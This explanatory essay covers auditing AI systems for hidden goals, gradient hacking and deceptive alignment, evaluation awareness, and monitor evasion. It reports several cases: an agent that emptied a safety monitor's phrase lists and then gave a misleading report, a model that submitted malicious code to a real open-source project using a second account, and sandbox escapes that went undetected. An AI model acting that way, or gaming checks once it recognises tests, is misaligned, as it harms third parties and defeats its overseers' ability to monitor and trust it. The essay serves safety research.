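An audit also needs a low rate of false alarms, which one can't measure if every model tested has a hidden behaviour, as in AuditBench. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, pressed a model with no implanted goal to name one. In 9% of its answers, it described something like a wish for users to become emotionally attached to it, which is one of the 14 test behaviours. A model's claim to have a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence unless its behaviour confirms it.

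### Implanted and learned goals

It is unclear how well these success rates apply to goals that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be too easy to check. They trained each behaviour in deliberately and briefly, and other research has found that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely, and there would be no document describing it for the model to repeat.

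In other ways the test models may be too hard, because the researchers trained them specifically not to disclose their habits, while an ordinary model's unwanted habit may be easy to find. Anthropic's agents found such habits when they helped examine Claude 4. One, which nobody had implanted, was a tendency to drift into spiritual language in long conversations.

The greatest difference is probably that the test models don't plan their concealment. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model reliably uses strategies to evade audits, such as working out when it is being examined. The experiments therefore show that auditors can often find a goal that a model merely avoids mentioning.

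### Can "does not deceive its operators" be made precise?

If nobody can specify good goals in general, developers might specify a narrower, especially important property. Honesty towards the people in charge is an obvious candidate, since an honest system would reveal its faults when asked.

A common definition is that a system lies if it states something it believes to be false in order to make someone believe it. A checker would need to identify the system's beliefs and its purpose in making the statement. Dalrymple and colleagues mention lying as another property that poses the same difficulties as harm. Interpretability may eventually make it possible to identify beliefs and purposes, but a proof would need exact definitions of them in terms of the network's weights or activations.

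Some parts of honesty don't involve beliefs. If an AI agent reports that a program passed its tests, a checker can require that the log contain a test run with that result. Ordinary software can enforce this precise rule. But one of Treutlein's saboteurs, asked to repair a crashing monitor for dangerous AI outputs, replaced its lists of suspicious phrases with empty lists. It then reported that it had simplified the monitor to avoid running out of memory and that the service should restart. Both statements could pass a comparison with the logs, but the report was deeply misleading because it omitted that the monitor would no longer detect those phrases.

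A different rule, against changing monitoring code without a person's approval, would have stopped this sabotage. The rule doesn't mention honesty or goals, and it applies to every agent whatever its task, much as the rule against null pointers applies to every program. Developers can write many such rules about files, network access and payments. But each rule covers only a kind of harm that somebody anticipated, and an agent with a bad goal may find another.

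Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, is only partly easy to check from outside. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers, one proving that aligning a system with all human values is intractable and the other giving a formal account of corrigibility as one of the few objectives that escape this result. The easy part to check is that the agent takes no further actions after the operators give a stop command, which the computer it runs on can enforce by ending the process. The requirement that the agent not influence whether they give the command is much harder to state precisely. Any useful report the agent makes on its own work affects that decision, so the rule would have to separate informing the operators from manipulating them.

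## Could a misaligned network become its own adversarial author?

Malware authors know which scanners they face, can choose almost any code that has the intended effect, and can test new versions until one evades detection. A misaligned network would be much harder to check if it could do the same with its own weights.

Gradient descent has two of an adversarial author's advantages. It can give the weights any values that lower the loss, whether or not people can interpret them, and it makes an enormous number of small changes. But ordinary training gives it no information about the tools developers will later use to examine the network. It would get that information if developers rewarded the network for passing a check. A capable network might also influence its own training, or write the programs and data that produce other networks.

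### Rewarding a network for passing a check

Suppose developers have a tool that estimates, from a network's internal activity, whether an answer is dishonest. They could run it once, after training, or they could add its result to the loss:

L = L_task + λ·L_check

Here λ determines how much the check counts. Gradient descent now changes the weights in ways that lower L_check. Some of these changes may make the network more honest. Others may leave it just as dishonest but change its activity so that the tool no longer responds. The formula doesn't favour the first kind of change, and the second can happen without the network having any goal of fooling anyone.

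Something similar can happen without gradients. Suppose a check misses a certain fault 10% of the time, and developers keep making small changes that don't repair the fault. If the results are independent, the chance that some version passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the check misses the fault once in 1,000 times, the chance is about 2%. A good check therefore remains reliable over a few audits of a finished model. But gradient descent may take a million steps, and if the check is part of the loss, each step also moves in a direction that improves the check's result.

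Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that models can pass checks for the wrong reasons. *AI safety at the frontier* (2025) summarises a study in which training reduced scheming partly because models recognised the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reports in *Updates on AISI's work* finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Developers can protect a check by keeping it out of training, but this depends on careful procedures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring and evaluation processes.

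Training against a sound check is much less risky. The bound in certified training is never below the true worst-case loss, so a network with a low bound must be robust. The remaining risk is that the specification may permit something nobody wanted, as when a sorting program satisfied its specification by returning an empty list.

### Gradient hacking

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered trained networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for outputs or plans that score well on some objective. In a footnote, they suggested that such a network might interfere with its own training. Evan Hubinger called this "gradient hacking" in a 2019 post of that name. The argument goes roughly like this:

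1. Training produces a network with an objective that differs from the one its developers intended.
2. The network has enough knowledge of its situation to predict that training may change this objective.
3. A network with a different objective would do less to achieve the present one, so the present objective gives the network a reason to prevent the change.
4. If the network performs well in training, gradient descent has less reason to change it. A network that performs well for this purpose is called deceptively aligned.
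5. The network might also make its performance depend on keeping its objective, so that any change to the objective raises the loss. Gradient descent would then leave the objective alone.

The fifth step is what distinguishes gradient hacking from ordinary deception, and a toy example with two numbers shows why it is doubtful. Let g measure how far training has moved the objective, from 0 (the original one) to 1 (the intended one). Let s measure how much the network's performance suffers when its objective changes. Suppose the loss is

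L = (1 − g) + s·g

If s is 0, increasing g lowers the loss, so gradient descent moves the objective to 1. If s is 3, increasing g from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss from 1 to 1.2, so gradient descent pushes g back to 0. The loss would be 0 at g = 1 and s = 0, but gradient descent follows only the local slope and doesn't jump there.

However, s also depends on weights, and gradient descent acts on every weight that affects the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to s is g, so s shrinks whenever g is above 0. Each training step uses different examples, which adds noise. If this noise keeps g at about 0.1 and the step size is 0.01, s falls by 0.001 per step. After about 2,000 steps, s drops below 1 and gradient descent then moves the objective.

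The defence lasts only if g stays at exactly 0, where the slope for s is also 0, or if something else protects s. But that protection would also consist of weights that gradient descent can change. The example shows that the defence has to survive the gradient descent it is supposed to control. It can't show that gradient hacking is impossible, because a real network doesn't store its objective and its defence as two separate numbers.

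Another objection is that a network has little access to its own parameters, whereas a malware author can read and edit the program and remember earlier versions. The network's weights aren't among its inputs, and running the network doesn't change them. It can affect its training only through what it computes on the training examples. Steering an update would be hard, because the network would have to predict how its outputs would change billions of weights that it can't read. It also keeps no record of earlier attempts, except for whatever traces gradient descent has left in the weights.

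A network has somewhat more influence in reinforcement learning, where it generates answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Its answers then determine part of what it learns from, but it still can't choose its weights.

Attempts to construct an example of gradient hacking have failed so far. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) describes spending a reasonable amount of time trying to build toy gradient hackers by hand, but says the failure may reflect a lack of creativity. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long group discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. These failures are only moderate evidence against gradient hacking, because nobody can write the weights of a capable language model by hand either.

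There seems to be no report of a network steering its own gradients in ordinary training, but researchers have observed some of what the earlier steps require. Current models often consider that they may be in a test. The models in hidden-objective audits concealed goals, though researchers had trained them to.

### Models as authors of code

A network can be an adversarial author without changing its own weights. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which can include code that trains, tests or monitors other models. Models also produce some of the data that later models learn from.

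An AI agent that writes a program can have all three of the malware author's advantages. It may be able to read the tests the program has to pass, it can choose among many programs that do the job, and it can run the tests again after each change. It has much less control over a successor's weights, because these still come from gradient descent and the agent can influence them only through the training code and data.

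Unlike an antivirus company, a developer can reject any code from its own agents that is too obscure to check, as the eBPF verifier does. The developer can also require a machine-checked proof for some components.

A model that can sabotage a successor also won't necessarily do so. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of research. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7, two Anthropic models, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6. UK AISI tested only a limited number of scenarios and can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

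### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, a model wrote hostile code for a real project while UK AISI was testing how well AI agents can attack computer systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it deliberately runs such tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

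The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off.

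*Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 kept to the rules at first but failed to enter the network. It then found that one of the simulated servers sometimes contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code to a real project there, apparently expecting the server to download it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. The model submitted a rewritten version and used a second account to argue for it, but the maintainer didn't accept that either. The run ended when the model used up its budget, and UK AISI knows of no harm.

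UK AISI then replayed the situation with simulated tools. Long tasks involve more text than a model can process at once, so the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

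With enough of these additions, when Mythos 5 was asked separately, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person. But it often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this behaviour as a form of motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid reasons they recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

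Deutscher quotes Anthropic's hypothesis that the model persisted because of a kind of momentum, in which its summaries and earlier actions implied that somebody had approved its approach. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly think the bias probably served to get the task done, though they call their evidence about its causes indirect.

Neither account involves a hidden long-term goal or a plan to defeat a checker, but the reasoning could still have misled one. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged a separate incident at the company involving Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. If training rewards finished tasks, it may favour reasoning that permits a model to finish them, which would make a monitor that relies on this reasoning less reliable.

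### Did the newer models improve?

UK AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether the attack was an isolated event. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
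| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but a low rate can have different causes. For example, GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

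The newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, as one would hope after better training. But they also suspected that they were in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the difference.

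The problem is partly the reverse for GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The model may therefore have attacked more often than it would in a challenge with real internet access, although the attacks still broke the instructions.

### Awareness of tests as knowledge of the checker

A model that recognises a test has some of the knowledge that malware authors get by buying a scanner. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than Anthropic believes.

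A model can often suspect a test, though, without being able to tell tests from real tasks. Santos-Grueiro's bound, V ≤ √(2I), limits the difference V between a system's behaviour in tests and in real use, given the information I that it has about which of the two it is in. Suppose tests and real tasks are equally common. If a model recognised every test and every real task, I would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and the bound would be 1.18, which rules out nothing because V can't exceed 1. But if a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and in 90% of real tasks, I would be only about 0.007 and V at most 0.12, as long as the model had no other clues.

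Developers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test during real use, as well as during tests. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, some models state during real use that they are in a simulation. This makes the suspicion less informative, but it creates another danger because a model may then treat real people as simulated.

Many developers also use monitors, often AI models, that read an agent's actions and written reasoning while it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Citing the study, ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about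 6 minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads written reasoning can miss whatever a model works out without writing it down.

In another experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded without triggering an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Because the models were following a request, these figures measure what they can do, not how often they would try it unprompted.

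### When is it safe to assume that nobody is working against the checker?

Before training, developers can check the training code and data. If people they trust wrote the code, they can use the usual tools for checking software, which will miss problems at their usual rates. If an AI agent of uncertain alignment wrote it, developers should treat it like code from a stranger, even if the agent has passed every behavioural test. The same applies to data that the agent generated or selected.

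It is reasonable to assume that nothing during training has shaped a network's weights to defeat a check, as long as the check has no influence on the training. This is the case for an interpretability tool that developers use only to observe. The assumption fails if they add the tool's result to the loss, and becomes less certain each time they retrain a model because it failed the check. Gradient hacking would also break the assumption, but so far it is a hypothesis with strong objections and no known example.

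After training, a model's weights stay fixed unless someone changes them, so a tool that reads only the weights examines the same network whether or not the model recognises the audit. Many interpretability tools also need the model's activations on particular texts, and these may differ if the texts look like a test. Behavioural tests are the most vulnerable, because a model that recognises one can behave well until it ends. For the most capable current models, developers can no longer assume that a good result in such a test predicts good behaviour in real use.

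A sound proof requires no assumption about who wrote the network. If α,β-CROWN correctly proves a condition about a collision-avoidance network, the condition holds even if an attacker chose every weight.
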